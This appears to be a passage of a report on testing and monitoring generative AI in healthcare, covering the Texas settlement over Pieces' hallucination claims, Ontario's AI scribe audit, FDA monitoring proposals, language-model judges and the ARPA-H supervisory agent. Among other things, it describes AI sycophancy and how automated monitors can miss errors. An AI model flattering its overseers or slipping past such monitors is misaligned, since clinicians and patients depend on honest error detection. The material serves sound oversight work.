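The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* quotes the state's finding that Pieces' accuracy claims "were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals". The state alleged that the claims may have broken its law against deceptive trade practices. Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024) note that Pieces also advertised software that drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". That advertising is arguably worse than an optimistic error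 rate, because it encourages staff to skip the review that is supposed to catch errors.

The state's case is hard to assess because its announcement included no corrected rate and, according to Healthcare Dive, the attorney general's office did not say how it investigated. Pieces may have miscounted, defined "severe" narrowly, or presented a defensible number in a misleading way.

Pieces would have struggled to prove its claim, whatever the true rate was. To show a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000, reviewers who never miss an error would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe one. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. A company would almost certainly need software to do most of the checking, and the claim would then depend on how many severe errors the software missed.

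Pieces paid no fine. It agreed to disclose, clearly and conspicuously, what any advertised metric or benchmark means and how the company calculated it. It also has to tell customers:

- what types of data and models it used to train its products
- what the products are for
- what limitations and risks to patients and staff it knows about, or could reasonably know about
- which misuses make errors or harm more likely.

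According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces could hire an independent auditor instead of disclosing its metrics itself. The agreement lasts five years, though the state can end it after one if the company asks.

Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stands by its hallucination rate. It told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which covers only how the company reports hallucination rates and does not mention the safety of its products. It added that it had classified errors by severity to calculate its rates, and that the industry has no standard way to classify hallucinations in hospital summaries.

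Pieces has a point about the missing standard, but that makes it more important for vendors to disclose their definitions. If every vendor decides for itself what counts as "severe", a hospital can't compare two vendors' rates without reading both definitions.

The agreement requires Pieces to explain how it calculates a metric, but not to show that the method works. Pieces could comply by disclosing that a language model produced the number, even if nobody had compared the model's judgments with clinicians'. A hospital would at least know what to ask next. The agreement also binds only Pieces, which Smarter Technologies bought in 2025, according to the AI Incident Database.

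### What buyers are told to ask for

Singer and colleagues suggest that buyers turn the Texas terms into questions for any vendor. Other guidance covers some of the same ground.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. They advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested and validated a tool and whether they checked it for bias. These are the right questions, but the guidance sets no minimum accuracy and no test for an automated evaluator. A hospital would have to decide whether an answer such as "our language-model judge passed 97% of drafts" is good enough.

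CHAI also has a template for a model card, a short standard document in which a developer describes a product's purpose, known risks and test results. The template has space to describe the test data and validation process behind each metric, so a carefully completed card could answer most of a buyer's questions. However, a hospital has no easy way to check what the developer writes.

NHS England relies instead on registration. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), NHS England told NHS organisations in April 2025 to use only AI note-taking systems registered with the MHRA as Class I medical devices. Vendors must also meet clinical requirements that establish accuracy. The auditor treats this as an example for Ontario, but manufacturers certify Class I devices themselves, so registration does not show that anyone outside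 the company has examined its scores. The MHRA has since said that some of these tools are not medical devices.

### What buyers do: the Ontario audit

Many US hospitals say they test AI on their own patients. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey and found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, but only 44% had checked them for bias. Predictive models are much easier to test than generative ones because a hospital can check whether the predicted event happened, so the survey is weak evidence that hospitals test AI-written notes.

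Ontario's purchase of AI scribes shows how one public buyer weighed accuracy. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors from which doctors and other health professionals could buy. Vendors first declared that their systems met requirements such as generating comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored the vendors out of 530 points.

The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points, or 4% of the total, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. A vendor needed 371 points overall but no minimum on any single criterion, so it could have scored zero for accuracy and still been approved.

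To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings of consultations, and medical professionals reviewed the notes. They found inaccuracies in the notes of all 20 approved vendors:

- Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned or a statement that the doctor had found no masses.
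- Seventeen missed key details of a patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two notes.

The clinicians' review was too small to estimate an error rate, but it served as a warning because it found wrong drugs at more than half of the vendors. The scoring system then made those findings almost irrelevant.

The test could also have made the vendors' products look better than they were, because the vendors produced the notes on their own premises. They had to declare that they hadn't edited the notes, but the auditor warned that they could have processed each recording several times. A vendor could then have submitted the best version without making a false declaration.

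Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases but rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy and security more weight, arguing that the combined weight of its mandatory and scored criteria was appropriate. Minimum scores are probably the more valuable change. Without them, even if accuracy were worth 20% of the points, a vendor whose software writes dangerous notes could make up the lost points on other criteria, such as having a head office in Toronto.

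Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, disputes how much the audit shows. He told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated, that newer systems are better, and that clinicians are expected to review the notes in every serious deployment. He is right that the test is poor evidence about current scribes. But Ontario's doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had reviewed a note, so the province was relying on a safeguard it did not enforce.

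Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* reports that more than 5,000 physicians have joined the programme and that there are no reported cases of patient harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people would trace a later injury back to a line missing from an old note.

Some Ontario doctors who use AI scribes think the press focused on the wrong problem. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they argue that the most significant finding was how heavily Supply Ontario relied on unverified information from vendors. For example, it asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results.

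### Who should do the testing?

After the Pieces settlement, Paxton said that hospitals "must consider whether AI products are appropriate", Legal Newsline reports. The provider groups Vaidya describes want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance instead.

Small hospitals have the strongest case for getting help with AI. According to the trade publication 24x7, the American Hospital Association told the FDA that small and rural hospitals, and safety-net hospitals that treat many patients who cannot pay, may not have the staff or technology to manage complex AI systems. It suggested training, technical assistance and possibly funding from several government agencies.

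In the same submission, the AHA asked the FDA to apply new measurement standards only to medical devices, not to the decision-support and administrative tools that the Cures Act excludes. It argued that wider rules would create unnecessary barriers and draw attention away from riskier products. Focusing on devices is a reasonable use of the FDA's limited time, but it would leave the AHA's smallest members to test the excluded tools without the FDA's help.

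The developer and the hospital could divide the work of checking a tool. Only the developer knows how it calculated its score, and it can spread the cost of validating an automated evaluator over all its customers. The hospital can check the tool against its own records, abbreviations and habits, which the developer doesn't know. Reading 200 drafts from its own patients at five minutes each would take about 17 hours, which even a small hospital could probably manage. This would reveal common faults, such as leaving out pending tests, but couldn't rule out rare ones. Even if the hospital found no serious errors in 200 drafts, the true rate could still be about 1.5%.

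Hospitals could also share an outside tester. Lawyers quoted by Epstein Becker Green thought the Pieces settlement might encourage policymakers to support a network of "assurance labs" that would screen AI tools. A lab could check a vendor's method once for hundreds of hospitals, though each hospital would still need to run a small test of its own.

### Reading a claim of "99% accurate"

Suppose the maker of the discharge-summary tool tells a hospital that it is "99% accurate". The hospital produces 10,000 summaries a year, each with about 40 factual claims. The hospital should first ask what the 99% is a percentage of, such as whole summaries or individual claims.

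| What the 99% counts | What the hospital should expect in a year |
|---|---|
| Claims that are correct | 4,000 wrong claims, spread over about 3,300 summaries if errors are independent |
| Summaries with no error at all | 100 summaries with an error |
| Summaries with no serious error | 100 summaries with a serious error, and an unknown number with minor ones |
| Detected errors that the software then removes | Unknown, because it depends on how many errors there were and how many the software missed |

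The same product can score differently depending on whether the score counts hallucinations or notes. TORTUS's *Hardening The Shell* describes software that removed 92.7% of the 193,410 hallucinations it had detected in notes, but removed every detected hallucination in only 81% of the affected consultations. The share of notes free of hallucinations rose from 34% to 86%, so about one note in seven still had at least one. TORTUS puts both the 93% and the 86% at the top of its page, but a buyer who remembered only the 93% could easily think that 7% of notes still had a problem.

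The hospital also needs the vendor's rules for what counts as an error. Under Abridge's rules, for example, a note that mentions diabetes is making a reasonable inference if the doctor talked about continuing metformin and monitoring blood sugar, though Abridge acknowledges that clinicians may disagree about such cases. The rules should also state whether omissions count, since a vendor that measures only hallucinations could score 99% with a tool that regularly leaves out follow-up appointments.

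A hospital should ask who judged the outputs. If a language model did, the hospital should also ask how many serious errors the model caught when clinicians checked it, with omissions counted separately, and whether those errors came from the product it is considering. If clinicians judged the outputs, it should ask how many there were, who paid them and how often they disagreed.

The vendor should report how many cases a score is based on, where they came from and which ones it left out. A score from simulated recordings, or from short stays for routine surgery, is weak evidence of how the AI will perform with elderly patients who take ten medications.

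Falk's objection to the Ontario audit also applies to good scores, because a high score for a 2024 system doesn't show how the version on sale now performs. The hospital should ask which version the vendor tested and when, and whether the vendor has since changed the underlying model, the prompts or the way the tool retrieves records.

**How many severe errors were there?** The number of severe errors and the number of summaries checked are more useful than a percentage alone, because they show how much evidence there is. Finding no severe errors means little if the vendor checked only 50 summaries.

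With good answers, the claim might become: "Three doctors with no ties to the company read 500 summaries that the current version wrote for real patients at two hospitals, and found a serious error in three of them." That is a rate of 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 1.7%. The hospital should expect about 60 summaries with a serious error each year, but the number could plausibly be from 12 to 175.

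The hospital can compare that range with the errors in its own doctors' summaries and decide how carefully staff need to check the drafts. It can also define a serious error in the contract and say who will count them, since a guarantee like the one Pieces offered is worth little if only the vendor counts the errors. If the vendor can't answer the questions, the hospital should treat "99% accurate" as advertising and read a sample of drafts from its own patients before it signs.

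## Can automated scores keep watch on a product after release?

Automated scores can help a hospital or manufacturer notice that a generative tool has got worse, as long as clinicians also read a random sample of the outputs that the scoring software passed. The usual way of monitoring medical devices relies on people reporting harm, and it catches few errors in text.

### Why adverse event reports miss errors in text

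In the United States, manufacturers, importers and health facilities must report certain problems with devices to the FDA. For a manufacturer, these are deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

Suppose the discharge-summary tool drops the instruction not to restart warfarin. If the signing doctor puts it back, no harm follows and nobody is likely to file a report. If the doctor misses the omission and the patient bleeds three weeks later, the emergency team has little reason to suspect a summary written at another hospital. In *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024) give this failure to recognise the device's role as one reason events go unreported. The tool is also probably not a device under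 US law, in which case the duty to report doesn't apply to it.

The record for older medical AI is not encouraging. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, leaving fewer than 20 for all the others. Most of the 943 came from a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter. Babic and colleagues point out that the makers of these products may be more diligent about reporting.

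The reports often lack basic facts. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional. Location matters a lot for AI because the same software can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Babic and colleagues also argue that typical AI problems don't fit the FDA's idea of a malfunction. A tool that performs worse on a new group of patients hasn't broken, and a single error doesn't show that its error rate has risen.

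Recalls offer a rough check on how much the reports miss. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices, 43 of which were recalled, with a median time from authorisation to recall of 458 days. They found no warning about 22 of those 43, before or after the recall, in MAUDE or in the safety notices that regulators in 18 European countries publish. They matched records by product and company name, so they may have missed some, and not every recall involves danger to patients. Even so, it seems that about half of these problems came to light some other way.

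### How drift arises

Drift can start in the model itself or in the conditions in which it is used. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs, infrastructure, user behaviour and clinical guidelines among the possible causes.

Even when the software stays the same, the mix of cases can change, which statisticians call covariate shift, or the right answer for a given case can change, which they call concept drift. Covariate shift occurs if the hospital opens a stroke unit and the discharge-summary tool has to summarise stays of a kind that used to be rare. Concept drift occurs if a ward starts entering planned doses in the field it used for current ones, so that the same entry calls for a different summary.

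A company that builds on another firm's language model also has to deal with changes that firm can make without asking. Innolitics reports that it asked the FDA in October 2024 whether rerunning a test every night would be enough to detect such a change. One of the 26 questions for the public in the August 2026 discussion paper covers vendor-initiated changes. The paper also suggests that model developers could file confidential information with the FDA, including commitments to notify companies of updates. Filing would be voluntary, so Innolitics advises companies to negotiate contracts that give them notice of changes and the right to stay on a fixed version.

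A nightly rerun of the stored cases would probably show that the model had changed, if the company had first measured how much the output varies when nothing has changed. It would be less reliable for showing whether the new model was worse, and it would not show how the model handles cases unlike the stored ones.

The judge may change at the same time as the tool. Suppose both run on models from one vendor, and an update doubles the number of serious errors from 100 to 200 in 10,000 summaries. If the judge still catches 80% of those errors but its specificity rises from 97% to 97.8%, it will flag about 376 summaries instead of 377. The monitoring chart would stay flat even though twice as many patients were at risk. The company can avoid this by keeping the judge on a fixed version and never updating both at once.

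### The FDA's 2025 request for comment

In September 2025 the FDA asked how people measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It noted that companies mostly evaluate these devices with stored data or static benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked what triggers a closer look, how organisations balance expert review against automated monitoring, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. The agency was most interested in methods already used at scale in clinics.

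More than 100 replies came in, and Healthcare Dive reports that they split largely by who would have to do the work. Hospitals and medical groups wanted monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it. Device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules, and patients wanted stronger and more open reporting.

The device lobby AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance, and that prescriptive new requirements could harm safety and innovation. But as Lenz explains, those rules require companies to verify a released product again when they change its design. A generative tool can get worse even if its maker doesn't change the design, so the rules might never require a new test.

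The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, another industry group, suggested that "locked" models, which don't change on their own, carry lower risk and may not need monitoring. Locking removes one source of drift, but the hospital with the new stroke unit would have the same trouble with a locked model. Also, a manufacturer can lock a model only if the model's vendor agrees.

In its reply, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to add AI-specific problems to adverse event reports and to match monitoring to risk, from periodic revalidation to ongoing surveillance. According to 24x7, it also suggested that manufacturers with detailed monitoring plans could get through clearance more easily. Its members would then get products sooner, and vendors would do most of the checking.

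Andrea Downing, of the patient advocacy group the Light Collective, wrote that people experience a faulty device as extra visits, extra tests, and confusion about why their care changed. The other groups left this out, and none of these effects appears in a score that software computes from a document. A hospital could fairly cheaply count some of them, such as calls from patients who don't understand their medication list.

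### Monitoring in the August 2026 discussion paper

The discussion paper turns these questions into proposals. Wilson Sonsini describes three approaches:

- Periodic benchmarking, in which the company retests the device against fixed thresholds on a schedule, and also after events such as a change of model.
- Clinician review of samples, in which independent clinicians assess real inputs and outputs against criteria set in advance.
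- Monitoring for degradation, in which the company looks for drift in the patients, the data or the model's components, again with thresholds set in advance.

MedTech Dive reports that the company would be responsible for this monitoring, although clinicians, hospitals and payers might have a role. European and British law already require manufacturers to monitor devices after release, but the FDA's list is more specific about how to do it.

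The three approaches catch different failures. Benchmarking is good at detecting a bad model update because the test cases stay the same, but for the same reason it can't detect a change in the hospital's patients. Drift monitoring can show that the average patient is now older or that notes have got longer, which is a reason to check the summaries more closely, though they may still be fine. Only clinician review directly measures errors in real output, and it is the most expensive of the three.

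Running an automated judge on every output and watching the flag rate is a poor way to avoid that expense at a single hospital. The judge from the earlier example, with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, would flag about 31 summaries a month, and chance alone would typically move that number by five or six. If serious errors doubled, the count would rise to about 38. Detecting that change with 80% power would take about 10,500 summaries from before the change and as many from after it, or roughly a year of each.

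A manufacturer with 50 such hospitals would collect 10,500 summaries in just over a week. Only the manufacturer can pool this data, which is a strong argument for making it responsible for monitoring. But a pooled figure would hide trouble at a single hospital. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* puts "recurrent local postmarket performance monitoring" at the centre of the agency's approach, and generative tools seem to need both pooled and local monitoring.

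Even a large number of scores won't reveal errors that the judge can't detect, such as those NHS England's judge may have missed when the team introduced a new disease.

### A monitoring design for discharge summaries

The judge is much more useful if a hospital uses it to choose which summaries clinicians read. Suppose clinicians read all 377 summaries that the judge flags in a year, plus a random 500 of the 9,623 that it passes. At five minutes each, the 877 reviews would take about 73 hours, or roughly an hour and a half a week.

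Of the 100 serious errors, 80 are among the flagged summaries and clinicians will find them all, assuming they read carefully. The other 20 are among the summaries that the judge passed. The random sample of 500 will contain about one of them on average, and each one found stands for about 19 in the whole group (9,623 / 500). The estimate is therefore:

error rate = (errors in the flagged summaries + 9,623 × errors in the sample / 500) / 10,000

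The standard error is about 0.2 points. If clinicians instead read 877 summaries drawn at random from all 10,000, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, and they would need to read more than 2,000 to match the mixed design. The mixed design is more precise because clinicians read every summary in the flagged group, which holds 80% of the errors in under 4% of the summaries, so that group adds no sampling error.

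The random sample will usually contain between zero and two errors, too few for the usual confidence interval formula (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) to be reliable. An exact interval, which is calculated from the probability of each possible count, avoids this.

| Serious errors in the random 500 | Chance of this result | Estimated rate | Usual 95% interval | Exact 95% interval |
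|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 0.80% | 0.80% to 0.80% | 0.8% to 1.5% |
| 1 | 38% | 0.99% | 0.62% to 1.37% | 0.8% to 1.9% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.18% | 0.65% to 1.72% | 0.8% to 2.2% |

If the sample contains no errors, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the hospital knew the rate exactly. If it contains one, the formula's lower limit is 62 errors a year, fewer than the 80 that clinicians have already found in the flagged group. The exact intervals are appropriately wide, because one error in a sample of 500 proves little.

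The hospital needs the random sample to check that the judge still catches 80% of errors, even though clinicians would read 500 summaries to find about one serious error. Without the sample, the hospital would find 80 errors, report a rate of 0.8%, and never learn about the other 20. That gap would be larger if the judge caught a smaller share of errors.

Suppose a model update makes the tool leave out follow-up tests, which adds 100 serious errors a year that the judge can't detect. Clinicians who read only flagged summaries would still find 80 errors, so the reported rate would stay at 0.8% while the true rate doubled to 2%. In the random sample, the expected number of errors would rise from one to about six. If the hospital investigated whenever it found four or more errors in that sample, it would have an 87% chance of noticing the problem and about a 2% chance of a false alarm in a normal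 year.

The hospital should mix the flagged and random summaries together without marking them, because reviewers who know that the judge flagged a summary will probably look harder at it. If the hospital spreads the random sample evenly over a year, reviewers will see about ten of those summaries a week and might not notice a bad update in January until the summer. The hospital could save much of the sample for the weeks after an update, but only if the vendor announces it.

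### Accepting more uncertainty before release

The FDA is considering whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring. Innolitics thinks this is the most important idea in the paper, and says it proposed something similar at the FDA's advisory committee in November 2024.

Innolitics argues that a premarket study tests one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch. Developers have to pay for the study before they earn anything, and some run out of money. Monitoring covers the version in use and the patients it is used on, continues as long as the product is on sale, and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Innolitics would profit from the change, but it is right that a test before release provides little evidence about the model that replaces the tested version six months later.

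The first argument against is that patients carry the extra risk while the evidence comes in. In the earlier invented example, 100 serious errors in drafts harmed five patients. If an update doubled the error rate and the hospital took six months to notice, the extra errors would harm two or three more patients there, and more at every other hospital using the same tool.

The trade also requires someone to act on bad results. Before release, a company has a strong reason to produce good evidence, because it can't earn money from its product without it. After release, it has customers who depend on the product and little reason to look hard for faults. Regulators also find it easier to refuse an application than to withdraw a tool that thousands of doctors use every day.

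Ren and colleagues provide some evidence that premarket studies matter. Companies or regulators recalled 2.6% of the AI devices that had a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those that did not, but the devices also differed in other ways. After adjustment for those differences, the clearest remaining link was that devices with no information about a study were 1.39 times as likely to be recalled at any given time. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect.

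Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to carry out the paper's postmarket ideas. The FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already says that data collected after release may allow it to authorise a device despite open questions about effectiveness, but it has been reluctant to do this for other devices, which is another reason to doubt that it would for generative AI. Lenz adds that if the FDA did change its habits for generative AI, it might do the same for other devices.

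Accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards is sensible mostly if monitoring could detect a failure before many people were hurt. A hospital that reads 877 discharge summaries a year can measure an error rate of about 1%, and the doctors who sign the summaries catch many of the errors. But if a chatbot wrongly told one person in 5,000 with chest pain to stay at home, 877 random reviews would have an 84% chance of finding no such case, and no doctor would check the advice before the patient saw it. The FDA would therefore need most of its evidence about the chatbot before release.

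The trade would also cover only devices, and Covington (2026) notes that the paper doesn't settle which generative functions are devices. Makers of note-taking and summarising tools that fall outside the definition would not have to monitor them for the FDA.

### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already trying a small version of the trade. Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, manufacturers can ask the agency not to enforce certain rules, including premarket authorisation, while they collect data from real patients. The pilot runs alongside ACCESS, a Medicare payment model for managing chronic conditions. It covers early and established heart, kidney and metabolic disease, muscle and joint pain, and depression or anxiety. The FDA began accepting applications on 2 January 2026 and expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four groups.

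Applicants must be based in the United States, and their devices must support clinician-supervised outpatient care. Devices that could pose a serious risk to patients are not eligible. The FDA suggests that applicants supply evidence that the device is adequately safe, a plan to reduce risks and monitor performance, goals for patient outcomes, and interim reports, perhaps every six months. It expects them to eventually apply for authorisation using data from the pilot.

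Unlike the monitoring proposals, TEMPO covers patients' outcomes as well as the quality of the software's output. But the FDA's list of suggested evidence doesn't include a comparison group. People tend to start treatment when their blood pressure or depression is at its worst, and many would improve somewhat without it, so a before-and-after comparison could make an ineffective device look useful. Excluding risky devices protects patients, but it also means the pilot can't show whether the trade would work for the products where it is most contentious.

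### Supervisory agents

The discussion paper asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could help with monitoring and how the FDA should evaluate them. Unlike a judge that scores outputs for a report, a supervisory agent can intervene while the product is in use.

ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, runs a programme called ADVOCATE to develop AI that manages heart disease between visits, including by changing prescriptions. The programme also funds a supervisor for that AI. ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the four-year, $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc will build the patient-facing agents, initially for heart failure. Stanford University will build the supervisor, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently.

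ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) requires the supervisor to read what patients tell the agent and how the agent replies, and to assess the risk, urgency, accuracy and uncertainty of each output. The supervisor then lets the output through or sends it to a clinician, and it can switch the agent to a safe mode if the agent's reasoning deteriorates. The stated aim is to remove the need for clinicians to approve every output. According to ARPA-H, Stanford's design filters for outliers, then applies fixed rules, and finally runs its most resource-intensive step, an auditing agent that gives a reason for each claim it checks.

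The programme addresses several of the problems that affect ordinary judges. The supervisor's developers must train it independently of the patient-facing agents, to limit what ARPA-H calls "AI sycophancy". They must also seek FDA qualification for it as a Medical Device Development Tool, which would let other companies use it for an agreed purpose. In the final phase, health systems will randomly assign patients to the AI or to usual care and compare hospital stays and deaths, so the evidence will include outcomes that automated scores don't measure.

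The accuracy targets are less reassuring. The supervisor should assess the clinical agent with more than 85% accuracy after one year and more than 95% after two. The published targets don't separate sensitivity from specificity, so they may have the same weakness as Innolitics' 95% target. By the two-year mark, the patient-facing agent is supposed to make serious errors less than 3% of the time, so a supervisor that approved everything could still pass. The evaluators could easily prevent this by also setting a minimum share of serious errors that the supervisor must catch.

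Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports that Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, considers the supervisor the harder of the two agents to build. It may also be harder to test. Clinicians will see the outputs that the supervisor sends them, and ARPA-H wants both agents to learn from clinicians' feedback. If that feedback comes only from cases the supervisor already doubted, it can teach the supervisor to raise fewer false alarms but not to recognise the errors it lets through. As with the hospital's discharge summaries, the health systems would need clinicians to read a random sample of what the supervisor approved.

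## What should an automated evaluator have to prove?

Regulators can already accept a measuring tool through qualification, a decision that companies can rely on the tool for one stated purpose without proving its accuracy again in every application. ARPA-H requires its supervisor's developers to seek qualification, and regulators have qualified an AI tool that scores liver biopsies. That case and a few others are the best available guide to what regulators should require of a language-model judge.

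### Tools the FDA has qualified

Under the FDA's Medical Device Development Tools programme, a developer first submits a proposal stating the tool's context of use: what it measures, who uses it, for which patients and at what stage of testing (*Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools*, 2023). The proposal also sets performance criteria and the results that would count as a pass. The FDA aims to reply in about 90 days, and the developer then collects the evidence. Once the FDA qualifies the tool, FDA reviewers should accept its results from any company that uses it within that context.

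An automated evaluator could fit the FDA's programme for qualifying device development tools, since its possible uses include checking device algorithms and monitoring devices after release. But the FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)* page lists only 21 tools qualified between October 2017 and February 2026, and none is a language-model judge. Eight are patient questionnaires, and several others simulate how implants heat up in an MRI scanner. The tools most like parts of an evaluator are a database of lethal heart rhythms and a rubric for rating cybersecurity flaws.

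The FDA's program for qualifying medical device development tools includes software that turns raw data into a score. Apple's Atrial Fibrillation History feature, for example, uses a watch's pulse sensor to estimate how much of the past week a person spent in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The FDA's *Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification* reports that Apple compared the watch with an electrocardiogram patch on 280 people, and the two estimates were within five percentage points of each other for 93% of them.

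In May 2024, about four months after Apple applied, the FDA qualified the feature for trials of devices that treat the condition by ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue. Only 36 of the 280 people had already had an ablation. In that group, the most relevant to these trials, the upper limit of the error was 15.4 points, just over Apple's preset maximum of 15. The FDA thought the small sample might explain this, but it also noted that ablation can change the heart's rhythm in a way that makes the watch less accurate. Because of this doubt, it allowed the watch to supply a secondary measure for comparing groups in a trial, but not to show by itself that an ablation device works.

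### The liver biopsy tool

Apple could check the watch against an electrical signal, but an automated judge of discharge summaries can only be checked against clinicians' opinions. A tool called AIM-NASH (also AIM-MASH) is therefore a closer precedent. It scores liver biopsies in drug trials for MASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease. Pathologists grade the fat, inflammation, ballooning (swollen cells) and scarring in these biopsies, and they often disagree.

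The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, accepted the tool in February 2025. Its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) sets out what the developer, the Boston company PathAI, had to do. PathAI trained the software on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists, tested it on biopsies from drug trials not used in training, and then locked it. The main accuracy study used 607 further biopsy samples. Two pathologists graded each sample, and a third settled disagreements. PathAI compared the tool's grades and those of individual pathologists with the panel's. It also had three sites scan the same slides to see whether the tool's scores changed.

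| Feature | Tool's kappa with panel | Single pathologists' kappa with panel | Tool's agreement with itself across sites | Pathologists' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.68 | 0.72 | 86% | 70% |
| Inflammation | 0.41 | 0.40 | 85% | 45% |
| Ballooning | 0.60 | 0.43 | 91% | 56% |
| Scarring | 0.65 | 0.63 | 87% | 62% |

To pass on accuracy, the tool's kappa could be at most 0.1 below the pathologists', allowing for chance. PathAI justified this margin partly on the grounds that pairs of expert pathologists differed from one another by about that much. The tool only just passed on fat, where the confidence interval extended to 0.095 below the pathologists' kappa. PathAI had also hoped to show agreement significantly above 85% on the scans from different sites, but did so only for ballooning. The EMA accepted this, understandably, since the pathologists themselves agreed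 far less often.

In a further study, the tool with a pathologist reviewing its scores did better than individual pathologists on inflammation and ballooning and no worse on fat and scarring. The EMA also pointed out that kappa doesn't show which way a tool errs, so PathAI had to supply separate figures for agreement on positive and negative findings.

The EMA granted a narrow context of use, in which the tool may help a single central pathologist select patients and measure results in phase 2 and 3 MASH trials, with slides from one model of scanner. The FDA followed in December 2025. Under FDA (2025), pathologists are fully responsible for the final reading, and according to PathAI's *A New Path Forward*, the tool can supply trial endpoints for accelerated approval.

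The pathologist's role is weaker than this suggests. In the workflow the EMA reviewed, a pathologist who is within one point of the tool's grade accepts it, and only a two-point gap sends the slide to a second pathologist. Ballooning is graded from 0 to 2, so the pathologist can dispute the tool's grade only when one grade is 0 and the other is 2. The EMA reports that rejections have been negligible so far. That could mean that the tool is very good or that pathologists rarely overrule it even when it is wrong. The EMA advised drug companies to check whether their results depend on whose scores they use for the rejected slides.

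Qualification was also slow. PathAI first met the FDA about the tool in January 2020, nearly six years before the decision. If a language-model judge took as long to qualify, the vendor would probably have withdrawn the underlying model by then.

### Credibility frameworks

Engineers have long had to decide when to trust a computer model, such as a simulation of the stress on a heart valve. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a standard for this in 2018, called V&V 40. The more a decision depends on the model, compared with other evidence, and the worse a wrong decision would be, the more proof the standard requires.

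In January 2025 the FDA proposed a similar approach for AI that produces evidence in drug applications. The company would define the question, the context of use and the risk, then write and carry out a plan to test the model, document the results and decide whether the model is good enough. In one FDA example, a model picks which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. The risk is high because the model alone would decide and a mistake could kill someone. In late August 2026, Covington still described the document as a draft and noted that the risk grid in the FDA's paper on generative devices resembles it.

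The draft doesn't cover devices, but its reasoning applies well to them. If a judge's pass rate is the only evidence that discharge summaries are safe, the company needs very strong proof that the judge is reliable. If clinicians also read a good random sample, the decision depends less on the judge, and weaker proof is enough. A company can reduce what it has to prove about its judge by collecting other evidence.

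### A set of requirements

The table proposes eleven requirements for a judge of clinical text. "Illustrative" means that the mark is a suggestion with no regulator behind it.

| Requirement | Test | Possible pass mark | Origin of the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of use | State the product, documents, patients, errors and decision that the score covers | Complete before testing starts | FDA guidance |
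| Fixed version | Record the model, prompt, settings and threshold | Results count only for that version | EMA |
| Independence | Disclose who built the model, wrote the prompt and paid the clinicians | No tie to the sponsor or the developer of the device's model | FDA discussion paper, quoted by Innolitics |
| Reference standard | Two clinicians read each draft without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settles disagreements | Every draft in the test | EMA |
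| Sensitivity by error type and severity | Count the panel's serious errors that the judge flags, with omissions separate | Lower confidence limit above 80% for each type | Illustrative |
| Patient groups | Repeat the count by age, language, specialty and number of drugs | No group more than 15 points below the overall figure | Illustrative |
| Repeated runs | Score the same drafts five times | Each run flags at least 90% of the drafts that another run flagged | Illustrative |
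| Comparison with a clinician | Compare the judge and single clinicians with the panel | Kappa at most 0.1 below the clinicians' | EMA |
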